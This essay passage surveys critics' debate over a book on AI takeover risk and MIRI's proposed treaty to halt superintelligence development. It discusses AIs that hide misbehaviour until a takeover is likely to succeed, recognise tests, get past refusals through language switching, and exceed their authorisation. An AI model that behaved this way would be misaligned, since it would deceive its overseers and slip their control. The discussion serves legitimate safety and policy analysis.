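Another commenter used simple numbers to show how smooth progress could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when it believes the chance has reached 23%. For 22 days its behaviour looks perfect. A very careful company might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it tries on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. The company would probably survive and learn something, but it would have taken a frightening risk.

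Barak objected that this AI seems to care only about taking over, whereas an AI with covert goals would do visible harm much earlier as it pursued them. He added that there would be many copies of the AI, as well as AIs from other companies, and that people would catch some of those that tried to escape.

One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming disagreed with him about how visible the failures would be. The co-author expected observed misbehaviour to fall to zero, because companies have commercial reasons to train away any they see and AIs are getting better at recognising tests. That would look like progress even if the underlying problem remained.

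The before-and-after argument shows that some AI will be the first that could take over and that nobody can fully rehearse for it, but not how much that AI's situation will differ from the last rehearsal. A sceptic in the same discussion pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. The best reason to expect a difference is that an AI able to take over has an incentive to rebel that weaker AIs lack. How much this matters depends on whether the AI has goals that rebellion would serve, so the argument still relies on the premise that training produces such goals.

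### Whether the case needs a sudden jump

Collier thinks the argument fails without a fast takeoff, which is a rapid, sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman ability. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. She replies that this assumes current AIs are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them can teach us nothing. She thinks people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She says the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends it.

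Harms answered that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story of Sable to avoid this assumption, which is why Sable takes control before it becomes a full superintelligence. He compared the situation to a killer asteroid detected late, when engineers already have spacecraft and relevant experience but get only one real chance to deflect it. He agreed that studying weaker AIs would help, and that having longer to do it would help more, but he argued that this would still not give anyone experience with AIs that can take over.

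In the comments, Clara Collier admitted that her wording had been too extreme, but maintained that the story needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between Sable and earlier AIs. As she described it, Sable wakes up overnight with a new ability and desire to escape, then takes over the world within months.

A defender of the book replied that she had got several details wrong. In the story, AIs had been having thoughts like Sable's since 2024, and Sable's makers designed it to reason in something other than human language. Sable is the first one smart enough for a plan to succeed, which has to happen at some point in any gradual story that ends in takeover. Bensinger added that Yudkowsky and Soares based Sable's sixteen-hour run on the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 model, which had recently done much better on a set of reasoning puzzles. He thinks everyone agrees that the field regularly makes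 advances of that size.

Collier asked why, if Sable only does more intensely what AIs were doing in 2024, studying those AIs wouldn't help people contain it. The book's answer is that safeguards often fail in new conditions. For example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users were still getting around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. Collier accepted that companies had often dismissed worrying behaviour, but she could not think of many cases where alignment had failed because the problem was technically too hard. She also complained that when the authors call an AI's capabilities deep and its safeguards shallow, their wording assumes that the capabilities will prevail.

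Shlegeris had a smaller quibble with the story, which was that he thinks a real company would, for practical reasons, increase the number of chips running Sable gradually. A commenter replied that even a company that went from 200 chips to 2,000, then 20,000 and 200,000 could miss the danger, because Sable might begin to misbehave at 40,000 chips and learn to hide it before the test at 200,000. Smaller steps would help, but the commenter asked how anyone could be sure that doubling the number each time was cautious enough. Shlegeris himself doubted that a slower increase would have saved a company as incautious as he expects real ones to be.

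Harms is right that the argument does not assume a sudden jump in ability. But Collier is right that gradual progress might give people a way to avoid extinction, and the book has to explain why it won't. Harms largely granted this, agreeing that the book does not show extinction to be certain. He wrote that what matters is whether "our future alignment skill will be up to the task".

One participant pointed out two ways to reject the idea of a single critical attempt. Someone can say that there will never be a moment when one failure costs humanity control, or that people will be ready for such a moment. MacAskill's plan relies mostly on people being ready.

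Another critic argued that there would be no single invention that people had to get right first time. The critic compared AIs to generations of genetically enhanced humans, each slightly more capable than the last and taking on more responsibility in companies and governments. One reply was that if control slips away gradually, the point of no return may pass long before anyone notices, by which time too much of the economy would depend on AI for people to stop.

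### From alchemy to the moon

The comparison with alchemy is about how much researchers would have to learn in the time they have. Collier thinks it misrepresents the alchemists, because real alchemical texts are painfully specific and Isaac Newton wrote about alchemy in much the same tone as he wrote about physics. Harms takes the comparison to mean that alchemists knew particular processes but not the general principles behind them, and that many became overconfident as a result.

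Scher, who had read or skimmed nearly every AI safety paper published in 2024, thought the comparison to alchemy was basically right. In his view, the field has no principled understanding of anything. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that the field cannot mature in time. Scher guessed that Shlegeris rejected this second claim, because Shlegeris expects earlier AIs to speed up the research enormously. Scher described this as going from alchemy to a first-try moon landing in about three years. He thought people were right to find that very crazy at first, but after thinking about it for some time, he found it only moderately crazy.

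A great deal of research could get done in three years if AIs did most of it. Getting from Newton's alchemy in the early 1690s to the moon landing in 1969 took about 275 years. To make the same progress in three, AIs would have to make research more than ninety times faster. That does not seem impossible for work that is mainly thinking and writing code. It seems less plausible for work that has to wait for long training runs, or for evidence about how a new kind of AI behaves once people are using it.

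Comparing the task to reaching the moon may also overstate its difficulty. Scher asked whether Shlegeris might think it was more like alchemists having to fly a blimp on the first try, or that no first try would ever be so critical. Bensinger does not think slower progress would change much. He thinks alchemists would have a better chance of making gold in ten years than in one, but he would not expect them to succeed in either case.

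### What the hopeful estimate amounts to

Two commenters under *I enjoyed most of IABIED* disagreed about this and gave rough estimates. The more pessimistic one had never heard a remotely realistic story in which things turned out well without an agreement to delay superintelligence for quite a while. This commenter gave perhaps a 5–15% chance that people would get lucky and use fairly advanced AIs to arrange the delay, and mainly feared a feedback loop in which AIs take over AI development and run it perhaps a thousand times faster than humans could. Aligning a human-level AI would then help little, because far stronger ones would follow almost at once.

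The other commenter was less sure that the loop would be fatal. They guessed that the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if progress ran at its natural speed and companies spent just 5% of their effort on well-chosen alignment work beyond what is commercially useful. The commenter thought that a shortage of computing power might hold back capabilities more than alignment, so alignment could pull ahead if the AIs doing the research were themselves aligned, which would be hard to achieve, and that companies might spend more on safety once they had advice from highly capable AIs.

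Both commenters put the chance of a lead time of more than one year at about 25%. The pessimist concluded that a plan needing such a lead would fail about 75% of the time for that reason alone. The more hopeful commenter thought extra time would help a lot but could imagine things going well without it, especially if AI improved relatively slowly.

When asked for a realistic story with a good ending, the hopeful commenter described one in which the American government and the leading companies would start by securing several years for safety work. Developers would raise their AIs to about the level of top human experts while keeping them under control. They would use these AIs to find ways of making scheming less likely, and gradually relax their controls as the AIs proved trustworthy. Finally, they would hand over to AIs that aligned their own successors. All this would fit into about two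 years of lead time.

The pessimist replied that a delay of several years was already the kind of coordination they had been asking for, and the two found that they agreed more than they had thought. They still disagreed about how to use the time. The pessimist wanted to use AIs to arrange a longer pause. The other thought that ten years might be much harder to secure than two, and that aligning somewhat stronger AIs might be easier than waiting.

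The more hopeful side's estimate of a 50% risk of takeover is still alarming, but it leaves room for safety work to make a large difference. Suppose the risk is 50% without a lead of more than a year and 20% with one (the 20% is invented). With a 25% chance of such a lead, the total risk is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.50, or 42.5%. If policy raised the chance of a lead to 75%, the total would fall to 27.5%. Someone who believes numbers like these has good reason to work on incremental measures, while someone who thinks the risk is 95% with or without such a lead has almost none.

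### Evidence from 2026

Bensinger complained in 2025 that people kept imagining AIs that would revolutionise alignment, and that each year passed without this happening. He asked what result would convince them the plan was not working. By spring 2026, there were at least some experiments to debate.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that corrects safety failures in language models with very little human help. The agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and vulnerability to some jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules).

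A month later, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) examined whether language models could help to align themselves. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it, a problem that resembles MacAskill's plan. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong one for an AI smarter than they are. The agents proposed ideas and ran experiments, and Anthropic found that they outperformed human researchers. According to a trade-press report, *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026), nine copies of Claude recovered 97% of the available performance in five days, while humans recovered 23% in seven.

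The broadest test came in August 2026, when Anthropic published a study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. They had AI agents retrain models to reduce ten common alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. They measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. For a hypothetical model that started at 60 out of 100, the agents would have raised the score to 94 and the humans to 68.

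The agents found fixes for all ten failures that did not make the models less capable. The best methods also worked on safety tests the researchers had held back, in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models more than four times larger than the ones the agents had practised on. Anthropic was testing its own AIs, so replication by outsiders would make the result more convincing.

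The reviewers wrote before these studies existed, so I am inferring their responses from their earlier arguments. MacAskill and Shlegeris could say that the first step of their plan now works on a small scale. AIs well short of superintelligence did useful alignment research, did some of it better than people, and produced methods that carried over to larger models. Bensinger's prediction of basically no progress looks too strong, unless he counts only a deep understanding of how AIs work as progress.

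MIRI could answer that the agents only found better patches. Researchers already knew about all ten failures and could score them, and the agents improved the scores by trial and error. A model four times larger still cannot take over the world, so every result comes from the period before failure becomes fatal. The studies also do not show whether an AI would do honest research when nobody could check the answer.

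One commenter on Barak's essay had said that a near-zero failure rate on alignment tasks within a model's abilities would change their expectations at least somewhat. Another immediately warned against trying to drive the rate to zero, because researchers would then treat every reduction as progress. The August study would probably encourage the first commenter and worry the second.

I think the studies support the critics' claim that AIs can make some contribution to alignment research. They are much weaker evidence on whether that research will be good enough in time, since the same agents can also speed up the development of more powerful AIs. Anthropic notes that its models now help build their successors. MacAskill's plan requires AI labour to help alignment research enough for it to keep up with capabilities, and a study of alignment work alone cannot measure that.

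In a separate study that is less encouraging for the plan, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. AI-assisted alignment would probably depend on very large teams, so developers may have to keep the team as a whole aligned, as well as each agent.

Developers also reported in 2026 that some of their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. Barak could point out that he expected failures like these, which were visible, fell far short of killing everyone, and could be studied. MIRI could reply, as a commenter had told Barak in 2025, that such warnings have appeared for years and companies have responded with one patch after another. The incidents alone do not show who is right. A more informative test would be whether a fix developed for one generation of agents still works on the next, when the new agents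 are better at finding ways around it.

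## What the proposed shutdown treaty would require

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think anyone will learn to align a superintelligence in time, so they want governments to stop everyone from building one. In the chapter "Shut It Down" they call for laws around the world against developing AI the way companies do now. The chapter gives few details, but two longer texts from MIRI supply them.

The book's online supplement includes a draft treaty, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI offered it as a starting point after members of Congress and others asked what legislation would help, and warned that its staff are not policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a longer agreement with much of the same wording. In May 2026, MIRI condensed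 the fifty-odd pages into a *Summary* (2026), and that July Scher and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings. In the abstract, they still claim that the plan would be technically enough to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today", but they admit that the political will does not exist.

The case for the agreement rests on a weaker premise than the book does. Scher and colleagues cite the book's thesis, but they argue from a 10% chance of extinction. They say many experts accept that estimate, and they call even that much risk unacceptable. A reader who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are far too confident could still accept this premise, but to support the agreement she would also have to believe that nothing less drastic would reduce the risk enough.

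### Which chips count

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an international authority monitor any group of more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Someone with nine could keep them as long as the authority could check how they were used, but some readers mistook the proposal for a ban on owning more than eight.

Both of MIRI's texts use Nvidia's H100 chip as their unit of measure. An H100 costs about $30,000, so the limit of eight would cost about $240,000, and few private individuals would ever reach it. AI companies far exceed it. A cluster of 200,000 chips, like the one that runs Sable in the book's story, is 25,000 times the limit.

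The draft treaty and the agreement both raise the limit to sixteen "H100-equivalents", meaning any set of chips with the combined computing speed of sixteen H100s. MIRI points out that this is twice what the book treats as clearly safe, but thinks it is probably still safe for some time. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, because groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, unlike data centres with 100,000.

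Within 120 days, governments would have to find every cluster above the limit and ensure it is in a facility that inspectors know about. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. The owner of a small cluster, such as one in a garage, would still own it but might have to move it to a bigger facility and use it remotely.

The book's wording also led to a dispute over whether the limit would cover consumer graphics cards, which can run AI models. Scher answered that a technical body would set the threshold. Both of MIRI's texts create such a body and give it a starting definition based on total capacity, regardless of the use the chips were sold for. If a gaming card had a fifth of an H100's speed and 24 gigabytes of memory, someone would need more than eighty in one place to exceed the draft treaty's limit. The agreement also limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes, so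 54 cards would be enough to exceed it. Scher and colleagues added the memory rule to stop people from splitting a forbidden training run among many small groups of chips.

Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if a very fast connection links them, or if people network them to work on the same task. Neighbors' gaming computers on home broadband would not form a cluster, but they could if their owners linked the graphics cards to train a model together.

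### What training governments would forbid

Both texts measure a training run by its FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. MIRI would rather base limits on what an AI can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

| Training run | Draft treaty | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10²² operations | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer reports it first; 30 days of silence from the agency counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing; only listed techniques allowed |
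| Over 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions | Forbidden, with possible exceptions |
| Over 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The chip limit makes the training limit easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s, running at about the highest realistic efficiency, would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, a 200,000-chip cluster would reach 10²⁴ in under an hour and a half.

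Developers had already trained models above the ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. Anyone can download some of those models, so governments could not realistically stop people from using them. The rule in the last row of the table is meant to stop people from making them much more capable.

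This would also end the plan to have each generation of AI help align the next. Researchers could still use existing models for alignment work, but nobody could train a stronger successor for those models to inspect. Scher and colleagues intend this, because they want to halt progress before any AI can automate AI research and consider it irresponsible to bet on automated alignment.

### Why the halt covers research

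Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to keep publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. Without this ban, the limits on chips and training would soon become ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. Nobody would have to report a training run that small, and sixteen H100s could finish it in three days.

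Progress could also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A method that did not use machine learning might need so little hardware that counting chips would be useless.

The draft treaty therefore restricts five kinds of research:

- better methods for building the most advanced models;
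- ways to spread training over many sites or run it on consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

An international office would sort this research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that is banned. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Prompting techniques, which get more out of a finished model without changing it, would not count as methods for building models.

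MIRI's draft treaty would let countries contribute money for research on alignment and interpretability. But it would restrict methods that improve capabilities or efficiency, whatever the researcher's purpose. A better way of training a model to follow instructions could easily improve both alignment and capabilities, and the office would have to decide whether the restrictions applied.

Each country would set penalties strong enough to deter violations. In its notes, MIRI says that if penalties need to be severe, governments could look to the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed death or prison for disclosing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent. It also suggests exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence could count as a crime against humanity. The treaty's articles contain neither suggestion.

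### Who would run it

The draft treaty and the agreement differ most in who makes decisions. The draft treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency, open to every country, with a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each get a seat, and all the countries in the treaty, with one vote each, elect the other ten. Most decisions need a majority. Under the agreement, the council starts with just the United States and China, and either can veto a decision. Other countries could join later.

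Suppose the head of the technical body learns of a training method that makes sixteen chips dangerous, and cuts the limit to eight. Under both texts, the change takes effect immediately but lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Under the draft treaty, eight countries could keep the new limit over American objections if the full council voted, while under the agreement either the United States or China could block it alone.

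Scher and colleagues argue that their version reflects who builds advanced AI. It also requires less trust in an international body, since each of the two governments would do its own checking as well. MIRI had already raised a two-country version as an alternative in its notes to the draft treaty.

### Inspection

Chips would need monitoring even after they were found, because a data centre that runs an approved chatbot could later train a forbidden model. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would watch declared clusters continuously, using tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of a data centre's declared work to check whether the results matched.

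One simple safeguard is to connect the chips with slow cables. As of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables would let a company serve its customers but not train new models. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

Both texts also cover chip factories. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from manufacture to installation in a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join.

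Research is harder to inspect because a few people with ordinary computers can do it. The draft treaty would allow officials to interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work and live, and place auditors inside some organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Governments would also have to offer whistleblowers asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not stop them from reporting a violation.

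Under the draft treaty, if satellite pictures showed a member country building an undeclared data centre, another member could file a complaint. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not satisfy the complainant, a majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The government would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could keep the site under surveillance and search anyone who left. The council could order at most twenty such inspections a year in any one country, unless it voted to change the number.

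### Sanctions, sabotage and force

If the council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what the draft treaty calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks to sabotage an AI project, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware.

A government could act without the council's permission if it had credible evidence that somebody was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits. Its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try other means, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to announce its targets and the conditions for stopping as soon as security allowed. It could not use the strike as a pretext for taking territory or changing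 a regime, and would have to stop once the agency certified that the prohibited work had ended.

Other members would agree not to treat a strike that followed the treaty's rules as an act of aggression, and the council would review it afterwards. The rules would also apply to countries that never signed. A non-member would not have agreed to tolerate a strike, so the members' promise would offer little protection against retaliation by the country most likely to be hit.

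MIRI acknowledges that treaties often leave such threats unspoken. It spells them out because it thinks the deterrent is central to the treaty and works better when everyone knows what will happen. The precedents it cites include the American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

Scher and colleagues use milder language in the main text of their paper. They write that countries could move beyond sanctions to "other means at their disposal", though the articles of their agreement also provide for Protective Actions. The draft treaty's notes on gathering chips into known sites mention making the chips easier to destroy, while the agreement's notes use the word "disable" and omit the Iranian strikes. This looks more like a change of tone than of policy.

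### What would continue

The treaty would let people keep using existing AI models and let companies keep selling access to them. Chipmakers could keep producing AI chips to run those models. Anyone could train a small model without asking permission. Member countries could trade ordinary computer chips with each other as they do now, except chips gathered into a cluster large enough for the treaty to cover.

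Both texts also allow for self-driving cars, medical AI, safety evaluations and other uses that officials judge safe. Some of these projects might get permission to train above 10²⁴ operations, but none would be automatically exempt. A company training a large model to read X-rays would have to wait for officials to create an exception for such work. The draft treaty requires two thirds of the council to agree to an exception, while the agreement leaves the decision to the technical body, subject to a veto from either country. MIRI concedes that its definition of AI may be too broad and needs narrowing so that nobody applies it to spellcheckers.

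Letting people run existing models may be a weaker part of the plan now than when MIRI wrote the draft treaty. In August 2025, MIRI judged that it was not obvious those models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Scher and colleagues accept that if AIs could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people used them, with more invasive measures. By 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its models helped to build their successors, so a treaty signed now might have to restrict some uses that the drafts would permit.

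### How the halt could end

The draft treaty sets no end date and no conditions for lifting the ban. MIRI left out a plan for what should follow because governments could agree to stop the race without agreeing on what comes next. Members would meet every three years to review how the treaty was working. Changing its basic purposes would require every member's consent, but a majority of the council could raise the training limits, so the ban might loosen gradually.

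Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the ban. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts would have to agree that their methods worked for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls against misuse, and AI development would resume in a single project under global monitoring. World leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power first. All this could take decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last longer in case that is not enough.

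A country could leave the draft treaty with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still use force against it if it tried to build superintelligence after leaving.

The halt could also end if it seemed to be failing. Scher and colleagues admit they cannot predict how well their safeguards would work against a secret government project. Leaders who suspected one might have to choose between keeping an agreement that someone else may be breaking and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

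## The objections to the treaty and MIRI's answers

MacAskill dismissed the treaty in one sentence of his review, on three grounds. He thought it was extremely unlikely to happen and that it distracted from technical and policy work people could already be doing. He also thought a badly implemented version could do harm, because slower developers would catch up while the leaders paused. Bensinger briefly answered all three objections in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

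MacAskill was reacting to the book's demand that governments everywhere make it illegal for AI companies to "charge ahead" as they have been. He later agreed that he had worded his objection badly. He supports government monitoring of computing power and wants society to be able to slow AI down in future, but he opposes a worldwide halt that starts now and may last for decades.

### Whether governments would agree

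Piper also doubted that a treaty was feasible. In The Argument she wrote that she did not expect the world to give up the wealth and hope that AI researchers promise, at least until somebody proved that superintelligence was possible, close and impossible to control. She pointed out that the United States cannot even stop its valuable chips from reaching China. She used this example to argue that people would never carry out a perfect plan for containing a superintelligence, but it is as much a problem for a treaty whose inspectors have to know where the chips are.

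She wants a ban anyway. If Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, she wrote, nobody would spend much time wondering whether the company was overselling it. She would tell voters that no company has the right to hand humanity's future to AIs, and would work with other countries to stop their companies too.

Bensinger answered that calling a new proposal unlikely can make it so. He argued that many ideas look politically hopeless and then suddenly become viable, and that some are valuable enough to promote even at long odds. He compared the silence about AI to the story of the emperor's new clothes, in which the first people to speak up do the most good.

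Bensinger's argument depends on how many people privately agree with him. Suppose 60 out of 100 legislators would support a treaty, but each believes that hardly anyone else would. Nobody proposes it, and everyone takes the silence as proof that it has no support. A few speeches could quickly correct that belief. But if only five of the hundred would support it, the same speeches would just reveal how weak the support was.

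Piper's review cites a Pew survey in which 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. Yudkowsky thinks it would be easier to persuade such a public to support a bigger demand than a smaller one. In Piper's paraphrase, he finds it insane to tell people that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits. Piper said she had no idea who was right about public opinion. People can worry about AI without supporting chip inspections and a ban on publishing research, and a survey of Americans doesn't measure opinion in China.

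In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz wrote that movements have often succeeded by demanding things no respectable politician would consider. He cited the abolition of slavery as a good movement that did this, and communism and fascism as bad ones. Because all of these movements won, they show that radical demands can succeed, but not how often they do. That would require a count of the ones that failed.

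Some people with government experience took the book seriously. An earlier roundup by Mowshowitz, *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, reprints endorsements from the book's website. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but wrote that the proposals "deserve serious consideration". Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official, called for collective action by governments without mentioning a treaty. The book's promoters chose these quotations, so they are weak evidence of what officials in general think.

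Two other commentators recommended or praised the book but doubted its remedy. The journalist Matthew Yglesias agreed that releasing a true superintelligence with today's understanding would be profoundly dangerous, but he did not find Yudkowsky and Soares persuasive about solutions. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, thought the book's claims were overconfident and, according to Mowshowitz's later roundup, warned about the downsides of shutting down AI development. He still called the book "a much-needed missing piece" because he thinks people building AI need to be more paranoid.

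### A halt that ends too soon

MacAskill worries that the treaty would let slower developers catch up. Suppose company A is two years ahead of company B when governments ban large training runs. A has to stop, while B keeps improving until it reaches the same limit. If the agreement collapses three years later and nobody has solved alignment, A and B start again at the same level. A has lost the lead time it could have spent on safety, and other companies may have caught up too.

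Bensinger replied only that governments would need to be careful about the details. MIRI's treaty texts contain a better answer. Their limits would apply to B as well as A, members could not normally sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, and Scher and colleagues want AI development to resume as a single project. If all of that worked, there would be no race to return to.

The objection is much stronger against a halt that covers only some countries, or one that breaks down early. Shlegeris thought MacAskill was worried about uneven bans like these. Campaigners who ask for a worldwide treaty might still end up with an uneven ban, such as an American law that stops only American companies.

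For MacAskill, the single project planned for after the halt raises a different problem, because it would centralise AI development about as much as possible. He considers coups and concentrated power an existential danger in their own right, and fears that people frightened by the book will accept intense centralisation. Scher and colleagues leave this problem for later, accepting that leaders might want to deal with the concentration of power before lifting the ban.

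MacAskill also disagrees with MIRI about when to slow down. He is unsure whether faster or slower progress would be better now, but leans towards thinking that faster is mildly good. He expects AIs to take over AI research eventually and speed it up. His best guess is that they would then fit three to five years of progress into one, and he gives a 10–20% chance to a much larger acceleration. He thinks that if this happens sooner, while the world has fewer chips, a shortage of computing power will make the speed-up slower and longer. Society would also take notice earlier. He wants to slow down the period when AIs do the research, and thinks that how it happens matters far more than when it happens.

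He illustrated this with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where researchers founded the field of AI. He thinks it would have been good if they had worked out how to build human-level AI that ran as efficiently as a brain, because computers take longer to build than software takes to improve, and they are easier to control. A commenter on the reply to MacAskill disagreed, arguing that AI would have improved slowly at first but would also have sped up computer production, all before anyone had thought about alignment. The commenter suggested that humanity might have passed the point of no return within a couple of decades.

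If MacAskill is right, a halt carries a risk unrelated to company B. Under the treaty, factories could go on making AI chips to run existing models. A ten-year halt might end with far more chips in the world than there are now, and AIs that then automated research could use all of them. MIRI could reduce this danger by limiting how many chips factories make, but its texts restrict better chip designs and manufacturing methods, not the number of chips. The danger matters much less, though, if alignment researchers use the ten years well.

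### Why these measures and not others

Hashim complained in Transformer that Yudkowsky and Soares barely explain why politicians should choose their measures, or what is wrong with the alternatives. A reader replied that nobody can cover everything in 233 pages and pointed him to the online material. That material, together with the longer agreement, explains how the measures fit together. It is less helpful on alternatives, most of which it rejects because they would not stop superintelligence. That reason persuades only readers who already think superintelligence must be stopped.

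Piper's review contains the most specific alternative. She divides the book's case into three premises that it argues for at length and two that it relies on but hardly defends. One of the latter is that nobody could soon build a superintelligence without giving it the ability to form and pursue long-term goals. She thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about this premise. People imagine a much better ChatGPT that would help to cure cancer and invent cheap clean energy but want nothing beyond answering questions honestly. Few imagine building a murderous machine and outwitting it.

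If such an AI is possible, governments could allow it and ban only the more independent kind. In his review, MacAskill similarly suggested that even people keen on a ban could limit it to AI trained on long tasks, AI with particular abilities, or AI that acts with enough independence.

A law like that would let a company sell a model that answers a chemist's questions about a protein, but would bar it from training one to run her laboratory for three months, ordering supplies and changing the plan whenever an experiment failed.

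The two are harder to separate than the example suggests, and some of the evidence comes from Piper herself. Even an AI that only answers questions sometimes has to plan its research, carry it out, work around errors and write up the results. Piper asked an AI to modify a computer game for her, and it did so perfectly on the first try. Companies are also spending billions of dollars on AIs that could work independently as employees, so they would fight this ban nearly as hard as a general one. Inspectors can also count chips more easily than they can judge what a company is training a model to do.

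Shlegeris says that he, Piper and MacAskill have similar positions overall, but he is less convinced than Piper that AIs without goals of their own could replace the dangerous kind. The essay *The title is reasonable* goes further, arguing that no AI could do months of original research without setting goals. This seems true of the products that companies most want to sell, though nobody has shown that it is true of every possible design.

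Bensinger replied to MacAskill that MIRI wants to stop the race towards superintelligence, and that self-driving cars and narrow medical AIs are separate issues. Their positions are closer than they seem, because a ban on very capable, very independent AIs would cover most of what MIRI fears. MIRI would enforce its ban by measuring computing power, while MacAskill would try to define the banned abilities in the law.

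Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wanted the book to say more about other ways of building AI. Mowshowitz answered that stopping the race to build language models would probably have to come first. That seems likely, because a company that switched to a safer but slower method would lose its customers to rivals that didn't.

### Stopping now or preparing to stop

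Piper thought the book also neglected a second premise, that there is no sense in waiting for more warnings, and she wasn't persuaded of it. Researchers have already caught AIs in complicated attempts at deception and learned a lot from these attempts, and they know far more about how AI could be dangerous than they did five years ago. Waiting for proof would be too risky if a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but she found the case for that scenario the weakest part of the book's argument.

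Hashim was more sympathetic. He accepted that if no "warning shot" will come before superintelligence, it may be sensible to shut everything down at once. The book compares AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where the ladder ends. Hashim agreed that the climbers must stop at some point until somebody works out how to make advanced AI safe. But the comparison alone doesn't show which rung they should stop on. If the rungs start to creak near the top, they can safely climb a bit further than if they don't.

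Kraus expects many warning signs before superintelligence arrives. Job losses, deepfake scams, autonomous weapons and bioterrorism could all alarm the public and push governments to act. The book's online supplement replies that humanity is not great at responding to shocks, but Kraus thinks a claim that sweeping would need its own book. Collier noted that even *AI 2027*, a scenario she considers relatively extreme, forecasts several competing AIs growing more power-seeking over several years, which would give people many chances to catch them.

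It makes sense for anyone who expects warnings to be ready to act on them. Bensinger argued from option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. Even people who think AI will probably turn out fine may want governments to be able to stop it later if it doesn't, and he thought those people should push hard for monitoring now.

His critics largely agreed. Shlegeris called MIRI's policy suggestions poor, but he wrote that the option to slow AI down in future would be extremely valuable, and MacAskill then adopted that statement as his own view. Bensinger asked Shlegeris how he thought governments could get this option, and said he felt silly for arguing about anything else first if everyone in the discussion wanted it.

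Suppose governments start monitoring in 2027 with a register of large chip clusters, and decide in 2029 to stop all large training runs. Inspectors would know where to go on the first day. Without a register, governments would spend the first months looking for chips, and anyone who wanted to hide some could do so in that time.

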